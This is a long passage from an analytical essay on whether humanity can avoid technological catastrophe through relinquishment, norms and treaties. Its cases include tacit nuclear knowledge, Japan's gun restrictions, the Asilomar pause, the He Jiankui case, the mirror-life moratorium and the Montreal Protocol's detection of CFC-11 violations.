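More moderate writers proposed limiting technology rather than keeping or abandoning all of it. The economist E. F. Schumacher, in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), compared technologies by the cost of equipment per job. He wanted a "£100 technology", between the "£1 technology" of a poor village and the "£1,000 technology" of a rich country, that would be more productive than traditional tools but simple enough for local people to run and repair. Ivan Illich, a social critic and former priest, was happy to keep the telephone, but he argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that tools start to defeat their own purpose beyond a certain scale, and that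 communities should set limits by political means.

Neither writer was mainly trying to prevent a global catastrophe, and their proposals would not necessarily prevent one. A country of small workshops and bicycles could still keep a few missile silos. To prevent a catastrophe, the limits would have to cover arsenals and high-risk laboratories, which employ very few people and could continue even if the rest of the economy became much simpler.

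### Planned reduction and collapse

A government that gave up technology by plan could choose the order of events. It could dismantle its warheads and destroy its stocks of dangerous pathogens first, while it still had trained staff to do the work, and keep its hospitals running throughout. In a collapse, nobody would choose the order, and the weapons would stay where they are after the people who guard them stopped getting paid.

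FC accepted that a breakdown would be very painful but argued that it should come soon, because the bigger the industrial system grows, the worse its breakdown will be. This argument is persuasive only if a breakdown is coming anyway. Someone who thinks industrial society has a good chance of becoming safe has no reason to cause a disaster to avoid a larger one.

The size of the disaster depends largely on food. Nitrogen fertiliser is made from ammonia, which the Haber-Bosch process produces from nitrogen in the air and hydrogen, usually obtained from natural gas. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser fed about 48 per cent of the world's people, and the energy scholar Vaclav Smil had earlier put the share at around 40 per cent. In a world of more than eight billion people, that is between three and four billion. If a collapse cut off the supply, rationing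 and changes of diet would save some of them, but the deaths could still exceed the several-million threshold for a catastrophe hundreds of times over, so such a collapse cannot count as an escape from catastrophe.

Humanity could reduce its dependence on fertiliser slowly and voluntarily. If low birth rates shrank the population by 0.7 per cent a year, it would halve in about a century without anyone starving. People could also eat less meat and grow more beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil. A society could give up nuclear weapons without giving up fertiliser, since factories were making ammonia by 1913, decades before the first nuclear weapon. Dependence on fertiliser is therefore a strong objection to a sudden or total return to earlier technology, but a weak one to giving up particular weapons.

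### Whether people could forget the bomb

In a 1995 study reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi dispute the familiar objection that nuclear weapons cannot be given up because nobody can uninvent them. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and store, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people pass on mostly by working together. Tacit knowledge can be lost when the last people who practise it die, even if the written records survive.

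The history of the first atomic bomb suggests that much of the necessary skill was tacit. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought in 1942 that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. An early plan for the whole laboratory provided for fewer than fifty people, including secretaries. Within three years the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

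Countries that tried to copy the bomb also struggled. Soviet scientists had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. American officials believed that China had given Pakistan a proven design, yet Pakistan reportedly needed several more years to make part of the design work. When MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, designers insisted that even the best computer programs could not replace judgement formed through testing.

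MacKenzie concludes that if all design and production stopped for about two generations, much of this skill might vanish, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it. This makes the case for going back stronger than the slogan that the bomb cannot be uninvented implies. He acknowledges, however, that the length of past programmes does not show how long design alone would take, because almost every programme also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. The evidence is also weaker because many of the designers opposed a test ban and so had a motive to stress the value of testing.

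He gives three further reasons for caution. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which would spare them much doubt and many false starts. They could learn related skills from nuclear power stations and conventional explosives work. And a group content with a crude weapon might avoid much of the difficulty. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American exercise of the 1960s that provides some evidence on this last point. The Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design on paper, but the British and Soviet experience suggests that much of the hard work would have come after the design stage.

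Mackenzie and Spinardi argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that states could reinvent nuclear weapons after disarming, but that doing so would be "much harder than commonly thought". The delay could be valuable, because a programme that needs thousands of people and several years gives other countries time to notice and respond.

States might not allow the skill to disappear, however. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* discusses "virtual deterrence", the idea that disarmed states could still deter one another by staying ready to rebuild. A state with this policy would train new designers. Partial forgetting is also dangerous, because if skills fade while the warheads remain, the people who maintain the arsenal will not fully understand it. During a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958, American designers came to trust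 their computer models more, and a later test revealed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons.

Giving up a technology may not require forgetting how to build it. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* points out that people drop technologies once they have no use for them, such as Project Orion, a plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a government would gain little by reviving Orion but might gain a great deal by being the only one with a bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger process in which states also dismantle the institutions and materials behind the weapons and change what the weapons mean to people. This process would make a return to nuclear weapons slower and less attractive, but not impossible.

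### Living through the dangerous century again

Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise a different objection. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might then be much lower than it is now, but as technology advanced again, people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialisation and biological hazards of the following century. After enough resets, they write, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

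Suppose, for illustration, that the century from 1924 carried a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. Resetting the world to 1924 once would mean facing that risk again, and people who survived it would be back where they are today, with the later dangers still to come. Ten resets would reduce the chance of survival to 60 per cent, and a hundred to less than 1 per cent.

The objection works against a temporary return. If people went back to the technology of 1924 and stayed there, they would face the risks of that time and none of the later ones, so the outcome would depend on how low those risks were and how long people could resist redeveloping what they had given up. On Ord's measure, which counts the years lost, a single reset could be a gain, because if a future invention is going to end humanity, the reset would delay that by a century.

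Redeveloping technology might also go differently from developing it the first time. People who remembered Hiroshima could try to agree on controls before anyone built a bomb, or they might race to build one because every government would already know that it works. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that history would largely repeat itself, which is reasonable if the same rivalries remain, but no evidence could settle the matter.

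### Natural dangers in a simpler world

Even a lasting return to earlier technology would leave people exposed to asteroids, volcanoes and new diseases, with fewer means of protection. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates how large the natural risk of extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A high yearly risk would make such long survival very unlikely.

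If the extinction rate were one in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so that figure is a plausible but less secure upper limit. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed gives the limit of one in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

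Survivorship bias could distort the calculation, since only a species that had survived could make it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this effect. In the simplest, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that survived to produce scientists would mostly have done so early, and those scientists would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if intelligent observers almost never appear early, which the researchers consider implausible.

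These limits apply unusually well to a low-technology future, because the record comes from ancestors who had no advanced technology. The fit is imperfect, since two billion farmers with ships and railways could spread a new disease much further than scattered bands of hunters could. But as *Extinction of the human species* points out, extinction would still require almost everyone to die, across very different environments.

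The natural risk of extinction is much smaller than the technological risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. A century of technological risk at 0.1 per cent a year adds up to as much as 87,000 years of natural risk at one in 870,000 a year, or 1,400 years at the most cautious limit of one in 14,000. So if a return to simpler technology removed most of the human-made danger and lasted, natural extinction would be a poor reason to reject it, except for someone planning for hundreds of thousands of years.

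The comparison changes if the concern is catastrophe rather than extinction. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and a world without modern medicine would suffer more such losses. They would be a serious drawback of going back, but they don't bear on the dependence claim, which is only about whether people can escape *technological* catastrophe.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are the hardest case for a simpler world, because nobody can stop one without advanced technology. In September 2022 NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a rock about 160 metres across that circles a larger asteroid. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly twelve hours by about half an hour, when NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The mission needed precise telescopes, a large rocket and a spacecraft that could steer itself in the last hours.

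Dimorphos is large enough to devastate a region but far too small to threaten humanity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least one kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least five kilometres across about once in six million. They think human extinction is plausible only with the larger kind. Nobody has tested a defence against an asteroid of that size.

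The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Asteroids that pass close by are much more common than asteroids that hit, so there would be many to choose from. This is known as the deflection dilemma. A perfect defence against kilometre-sized asteroids would remove a yearly risk of impact of about one in 500,000. If it created a greater yearly risk of someone steering such an asteroid into the Earth, the defence would make the world less safe.

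There are practical reasons to think the chance of misuse is small, though few people would claim to know that it is that low. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about three millimetres per second. An attacker would have to find a suitable asteroid, push it with great accuracy and wait, probably for years, while astronomers watched it change course. A government able to do this could do terrible harm much faster with missiles. Sagan and Ostro advised looking for dangerous asteroids first and not building systems to move them until they were needed. This would avoid much of the danger, but only a society that had kept its space industry could follow the advice.

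### Japan and the gun

Defenders of giving up technology often cite Japan as a precedent. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin argued that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any country in Europe, and that it then gave them up. From 1607 the shogunate, the military government, concentrated gunmaking in a few places and controlled the orders. Production dwindled, and for more than two centuries the sword was again the main weapon. Perrin partly credited the warrior class, who disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. He took this history as proof that a people can give up a weapon while other technology advances, and he had nuclear weapons in mind.

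Historians have found Japan's retreat from guns less complete than Perrin suggested. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes villages where farmers kept guns to hunt and to drive wild animals off their crops. Regional lords also kept guns in their armouries. The long peace explains much of what Perrin saw, because armies had little reason to buy or improve guns after the last major fighting ended in 1638. Japan restricted firearms and let military gunnery stagnate, but people still knew how to make and use them.

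Foreign pressure ended the arrangement. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japanese leaders saw that they could not resist modern artillery, so the shogunate and its domestic rivals began to buy Western weapons. By 1868 the two sides were using these weapons against each other in a civil war.

The shogunate restricted guns through licences, inspectors and control of the workshops, so restraint within one country did not need advanced technology. The restrictions lasted until they were tested by an armed rival that had never agreed to them. A worldwide return to simpler technology would leave no outside power like Perry's, but any country that secretly rearmed could pose the same threat. Nuclear weapons might be easier to police than muskets in one respect, because rebuilding them would take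 a large organisation several years, whereas a village smith could make a gun. Other governments would still have to find that organisation in time and agree to stop it.

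## Restraint through norms, law and treaties

Japan's gun controls applied to only one country, but preventing technological catastrophe would usually require restraint in many. Premise (3) is that such restraint works only with monitoring that needs advanced technology. The best case against this premise is that scientists, companies and governments have several times declined to make or use something that promised them money, fame or victory, and they relied mostly on institutions and instruments they already had. Several influential writers have doubted that such restraint can last, and a defender of the institutional route has to answer them first.

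### Von Neumann's objections to bans

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, traced the danger of technology to the limited size of the Earth. For two centuries, industrial societies had spread over more territory and formed larger political units, which relieved the tensions that new technology created. By 1955 there was little room left to expand, because a weapon launched from one country could reach any other. Von Neumann, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected the crisis to grow far worse by 1980.

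Von Neumann considered banning the most dangerous technologies and called the idea a "pseudosolution". He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that stopping one branch for good would mean stopping them all, and that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Governments had tried hard to keep military science apart from open science, and he thought they succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A lead of a few years can help in an arms race, but a ban on a catastrophic technology would have to last much longer than that.

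Because useful and harmful research are so closely related, a country that breaks the ban can also gain a military advantage from work it describes as civilian. The ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement. He argued that any authority able to enforce it would be so powerful and well designed that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems. He gave most weight to a cultural objection, that industrial civilisation is committed to inquiry and would accept a ban only after the disasters the ban was meant to prevent had happened.

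Later events count against parts of this argument. Governments banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer, without ending chemistry or founding a world government. Some secrets have also lasted longer than five years. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg describes the American practice of placing secrecy orders on patents, including some for enriching uranium with lasers. He judges that the practice kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced follow-on work even after officials lifted the orders. Von Neumann's point about cheating is harder to answer, because it applies wherever a violator would gain a decisive advantage. The CFC ban doesn't refute it, since a factory that used banned CFCs gained only slightly cheaper foam.

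Even a short delay may be worth more than von Neumann allowed. Clancy (2024) argues in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that if AI is about to transform society, holding back a dangerous technology for several years could be quite valuable. Von Neumann seems to have thought a delay of that length was feasible.

Von Neumann was pessimistic about bans, but that does not mean he supported the dependence claim. He thought abolishing war would be a much better solution than prohibiting technology, though he doubted the revulsion against war would last. Failing that, he expected safety to come from a long series of small, correct decisions and from new political forms. He called for the human qualities of "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

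### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's 2009 technological completion conjecture is a more general form of the pessimists' case. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, funding decisions and bans would affect only when those capabilities arrive and in what order.

The conjecture relies on the fact that general progress makes neglected inventions easier to develop. Suppose a forbidden weapon would cost $1 billion to develop today and the cost halves every decade. After a century it would cost about $1 million. At the start only a government could break the ban, but by the end a small company could, and eventually someone might develop it with very little effort. A ban that is never tightened therefore becomes easier to break each year.

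Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent, successful ban would be an example of the second, so anyone who accepts the conjecture already assumes that such bans will fail and cannot use it to prove that they are impossible.

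The conjecture's wording also leaves room for restraint in how people use a technology. Bostrom notes that having a capability does not imply using it. Sandberg reads the conjecture as a claim that an advanced civilisation either has each significant capability or could achieve it if needed or desired. On that reading, the conjecture would still be true if a civilisation knew how to make a lethal virus but never made one. Restraint would then have to influence people's choices, because they would already have the knowledge.

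The historical evidence for the conjecture is suggestive but one-sided. Sandberg cites Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine with a rotating screw, which anticipated the helicopter by about four centuries, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, designed in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. These examples show that old ideas can be revived when conditions improve. But nobody was trying to stop helicopters, so these cases are weak evidence of how long a determined ban could last.

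Competition between countries gives the conjecture more support. Bostrom observes that when a country adopted policies that stopped growth, other countries kept developing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. Japan's experience with Commodore Perry fits this pattern. The pattern is a reason to extend restraint to every serious competitor, and to limit it to what a country can give up and still defend itself.

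### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known argument for such limits in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves. An engineered organism could go on spreading, whereas a bomb explodes once. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large installations, while knowledge of these newer fields could be copied freely.

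Joy considered defensive technology and rejected it. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of microscopic machines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the living world, as an immune system can attack the body. He thought similar defences against robotics and genetic engineering would either arrive too late or be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The remaining option was relinquishment, a deliberate decision to give up a dangerous technology or not to develop it. For Joy this included limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

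His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons would have been very hard to create but easy for others to copy, so the United States concluded that it was safer without them. This kind of restraint needs little monitoring because it is in a country's interest whatever its rivals do, but it is uncommon. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal to fall back on, and a country without one might have chosen differently.

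Joy expected that verifying relinquishment would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, both at physical sites and in cyberspace, because companies would develop the new technologies for ordinary commercial reasons. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strict code of conduct and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. His proposal therefore gives premise (3) some support where a technology has many civilian uses, even though he opposed relying on new defences.

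Critics of relinquishing dangerous technologies thought the plan hopeless. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the development of these technologies was inevitable and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic. However, calling a technology inevitable doesn't show that a ban would fail, and guidelines with oversight are themselves a form of restraint. The two sides differ over how much research to forbid, and both need a way to deal with people who ignore the rules.

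### Problems without a technical solution

The weapons scientists Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York had made a narrower case for restraint during the Cold War. Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had been chief scientist at the Pentagon. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), they argued that the United States had become less safe as its military power grew, and that "this dilemma has no technical solution". A Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions by the late 1950s and about 100 million by 1964. The Soviet Union was in the same position or a worse one.

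Wiesner and York's main example was Nike-Zeus, a system meant to protect 50 to 70 American cities by shooting down incoming warheads. Even stopping 90 per cent of the warheads would have been a failure, because the rest could still destroy the cities. Once the system looked feasible, designers of offensive missiles responded with decoys and with rockets that released several warheads at once. Nike-Zeus would not have been fully in place until the end of the 1960s, and by then it would have faced much more advanced weapons than those it was designed to stop. Wiesner and York concluded that work on defence was the best way to encourage the inventions that defeat it.

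They recommended arms control, beginning with the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space. The total explosive power of all tests had been doubling every three years, and the treaty stopped that growth for the time being. They wanted to extend the ban to underground tests and then move on to disarmament, using inspection procedures that required no future invention and that negotiators in Geneva had nearly agreed on.

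In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) applied their phrase much more widely. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values or morality. He argued that some problems have no technical solution, and gave the example of a pasture open to everyone.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner £100 but does £150 of damage to the grass, which all ten bear equally. The owner gains £100 and loses £15, so adding the cow pays. But if all ten herders add a cow, each gains £100 and loses £150. Better grass would only postpone the problem, because the herders would add more cows. An arms race has the same structure when each country gains from a new weapon but all are worse off once everyone has it.

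Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". If the herders agree to a fine of £100 for every extra cow, adding one no longer pays, but enforcing the fine requires someone to count the cows. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), described communities that enforced such agreements without modern equipment and often without much help from the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because the villagers could see each other's cows and barns. Hidden laboratories are much harder to detect.

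These arguments are weaker evidence against the dependence claim than they may appear. Wiesner and York warned against looking for solutions in science and technology *only*. If they were right, technology alone is not enough for escape, but it could still be necessary, for example if a treaty would fail without satellites. Their argument also shows that a new invention can make a conflict worse if the other side can adapt to it, which matters to anyone defending the comparative version of the claim.

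### Temptations that people resisted

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected examples of restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) to counter the belief that nobody can slow a technology that offers large rewards. Her list includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts later studied several such cases as "resisted technological temptations". Grace was especially struck by the genetic modification of humans. It could in principle make a country more competitive, but hardly any country has pursued it, even though countries had no formal agreement to abstain.

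Her examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is to their advantage. But the temptation was much stronger in some cases than in others, and people resisted it for different reasons. High costs, slow approval and fear of accidents held back nuclear power in many countries. Sandberg thinks the ban on human cloning succeeded because very few people wanted clones. The five cases below involve stronger temptations or greater dangers.

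| Case | Temptation | Who could defect | How others would find out | Technical substitute | How long restraint has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar pause on recombinant DNA | A powerful new research method | Perhaps a few dozen laboratories | Publications, colleagues and funders | Weakened bacteria that made the work safer | About seven months, followed by rules that became looser |
| Heritable human gene editing | Preventing inherited disease, and perhaps enhancing children | Thousands of fertility clinics, with expert help | Trial registers, journalists and boasting | Embryo screening, for most couples | Since 2015, with one known breach in 2018 |
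| Montreal Protocol | Cheap chemicals for cooling and foam | A few dozen large producers, and later small illegal plants | Trade records and air samples | Other chemicals and processes | Since 1989, with a serious breach after 2012 |
| Non-use of nuclear weapons | Winning a war or avoiding defeat | One state in 1945, nine now | The explosion itself | Accurate conventional weapons, for many targets | Since August 1945 |
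| Not building mirror life | Scientific fame and possible new drugs | Few laboratories now, perhaps many later | Publications, grants and orders for materials | Mirror-image molecules made by chemists | Since December 2024, but nobody can yet build it |

The Asilomar pause was meant to be short. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. They were concerned that bacteria carrying foreign genes might cause disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. One rule required scientists to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so a technical measure helped to end the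 pause.

Researchers did not always follow the rules. In 1977 a group in San Francisco competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet approved. They said they destroyed the results and started again. The seven-month pause, among scientists who mostly knew one another, is evidence that professional norms can work quickly, but it is weak evidence that they could stop a valuable technology permanently, which the people at Asilomar weren't trying to do.

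Restraint over heritable gene editing has lasted longer, though one scientist defied it. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until safety and social consent were much better established. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and none explicitly allowed them.

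The law punished He Jiankui but didn't prevent the births of the gene-edited babies. Other people learned of his work because a journalist found the clinical trial in a public register and because he wanted credit for it. Someone who wanted to keep such work secret might have succeeded. The temptation to edit embryos has also been limited so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can choose an unaffected embryo through screening. It may grow, since by late 2025 American start-ups were openly raising money to study embryo editing.

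Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains only part of this. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan both accepted failure without using nuclear weapons, although their opponents had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that leaders came to regard the weapons as morally unacceptable, even when they saw some military use for them.

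Public opinion suggests a weaker taboo against using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. This suggests that accurate conventional weapons have helped restraint last by making nuclear weapons less useful. However, the survey asked about an imaginary attack, and a president would have to consider far more than the chance of success.

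Mirror life is the newest case. Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might be unable to control it. They recommended that nobody build one unless strong evidence showed it was safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium.

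In October 2026, compliance with the call was still voluntary, and no treaty required it. Scientists also disagreed about where research should stop, because some of the steps towards a mirror cell, such as building a mirror-image version of the machinery that makes proteins, could be useful in medicine. The group behind the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so researchers have given up very little and the restraint has hardly been tested. The advantage of acting early is that no company yet depends on the technology and few people have built their careers on it.

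### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that made a profitable industry stop. In the 1980s factories produced about a million tonnes of CFCs a year for refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and cleaning electronics. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which they had measured with an instrument whose basic design dated from the 1920s.

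Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It originally required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. A fund paid for much of the change in poorer countries, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which made refusing to join expensive. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

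Substitutes for CFCs helped the treaty succeed, but only some were available when governments signed it. Propane and butane could replace CFCs in many aerosols, and the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The main replacements for refrigerators and air conditioning were not yet in commercial production. The prospect of a ban helped to produce the missing substitutes, which made the ban tolerable. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or avoid cleaning them.

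This sequence partly supports both sides. New technology made the phase-out much cheaper, and governments might not have agreed to a complete ban without it. But an institution sped up its development, and the inventions were modest enough for a chemical company to make within a few years. Some were also harmful. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

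Officials checked compliance mostly through paperwork. Governments reported production, imports and exports, and officials could check most of the figures because the factories were large and few. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, but not enough to stop the overall decline. Air samples exposed a more serious breach that came later.

Stations around the world, run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and by a separate international network, measure CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. Scientists can work out total emissions from these measurements because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. If M is the amount in the air, τ its average lifetime and ΔM the change in M over a year, then yearly emissions are

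E = M/τ + ΔM.

In the mid-2010s, the air held about 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, with an average lifetime of about 57 years, so about 93,000 tonnes broke down each year. With no emissions, the total would have fallen by that amount. It was falling by only about 25,000 tonnes a year, so people must have been releasing around 68,000 tonnes a year.

Much of that was legal, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but those leaks should shrink with time. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, and that the extra gas probably came from eastern Asia. Countries had reported almost no new production, so somebody was breaking the rules.

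The global measurements could not show which factories were responsible for the emissions. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted 21 foam companies in China, and 18 of them said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China increased its inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

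The network was advanced technology, because its instruments had to measure a few hundred parts of gas in a trillion parts of air. But in 1957, thirty years before the treaty, James Lovelock had invented the detector that first made such measurements possible. The episode therefore supports the weaker claim that escaping catastrophe requires existing advanced capabilities, and counts against the claim that it requires new ones. Its support for the weaker claim is only partial, because most of the reduction had already come from paperwork.

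Luck also helped expose the emissions. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the globe, so using large amounts leaves a trace, and the stations in Korea and Japan happened to be downwind of the factories. Still, about five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. Several years of illegal foam production set the ozone layer's recovery back only slightly, but a warning five years after somebody released an engineered virus would be useless.

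### Selected successes and single defectors

A fair test of how often restraint works would count failures as well as famous successes, and Sandberg lists several failures. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s but failed because code was too easy to copy and send abroad. Decades of global effort have not stopped the production of illegal drugs, and have probably hindered scientific research on the drugs more than their production. When the US government restricted funding for research on embryonic stem cells, private donors and individual states funded it instead.

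Some apparent successes were also easy to achieve. A 1977 treaty prohibits weather modification as a weapon, but nobody has yet developed militarily useful weather control. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is more impressive because such weapons seemed close to production, and the Red Cross called it the first advance ban on a weapon of military interest since 1868. Yet Sandberg notes that armies showed little interest in blinding lasers and that some have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment.

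He concludes from such cases that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans he studied was completely effective. He expects that somebody will eventually develop cheap, easily hidden and deadly technologies despite any attempt to ban them.

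The number of possible defectors matters greatly if one is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of N actors has the same small, independent chance p of breaking a ban in any year. The chance that nobody breaks it in T years is

(1 − p)^(N × T).

If nine actors each have a one in 1,000 chance of breaching a ban in any given year, the ban has a 41 per cent chance of lasting a century without a breach. With 10,000 actors, each would have to be about a thousand times more reliable to give nearly the same result. This calculation assumes that actors behave independently, although real actors influence one another. A strong norm can restrain all of them at once, and one visible breach can encourage others. But a large group is likely to include a few people who are unusually reckless or unusually confident that the danger is exaggerated, and any one of them could breach the ban.

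A long record of restraint is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent in each year since 1945, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of getting through all 81 years without it. The same yearly risk would give a 63 per cent chance of nuclear use over the next century. Much higher risks are unlikely, because at 5 per cent a year the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been less than 2 per cent.

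A norm that most people obey most of the time is good enough for dangers whose harm grows with the number of violations. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, and the illegal foam factories delayed the recovery of the ozone layer a little. But one release of a self-spreading organism might do almost as much damage as a hundred. An engineered pandemic virus would pose this risk, and so would mirror life if the warnings about it are right.

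Forecasters do not expect existing restraint to remove this danger. In the forecasting tournament that Clancy uses, the median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median subject expert gave about 10 per cent. Both groups knew of the existing treaty and strong taboo against biological weapons. Their forecasts include accidents as well as attacks, so they do not measure the failure of restraint alone. The gap between the groups also shows how uncertain these estimates are.

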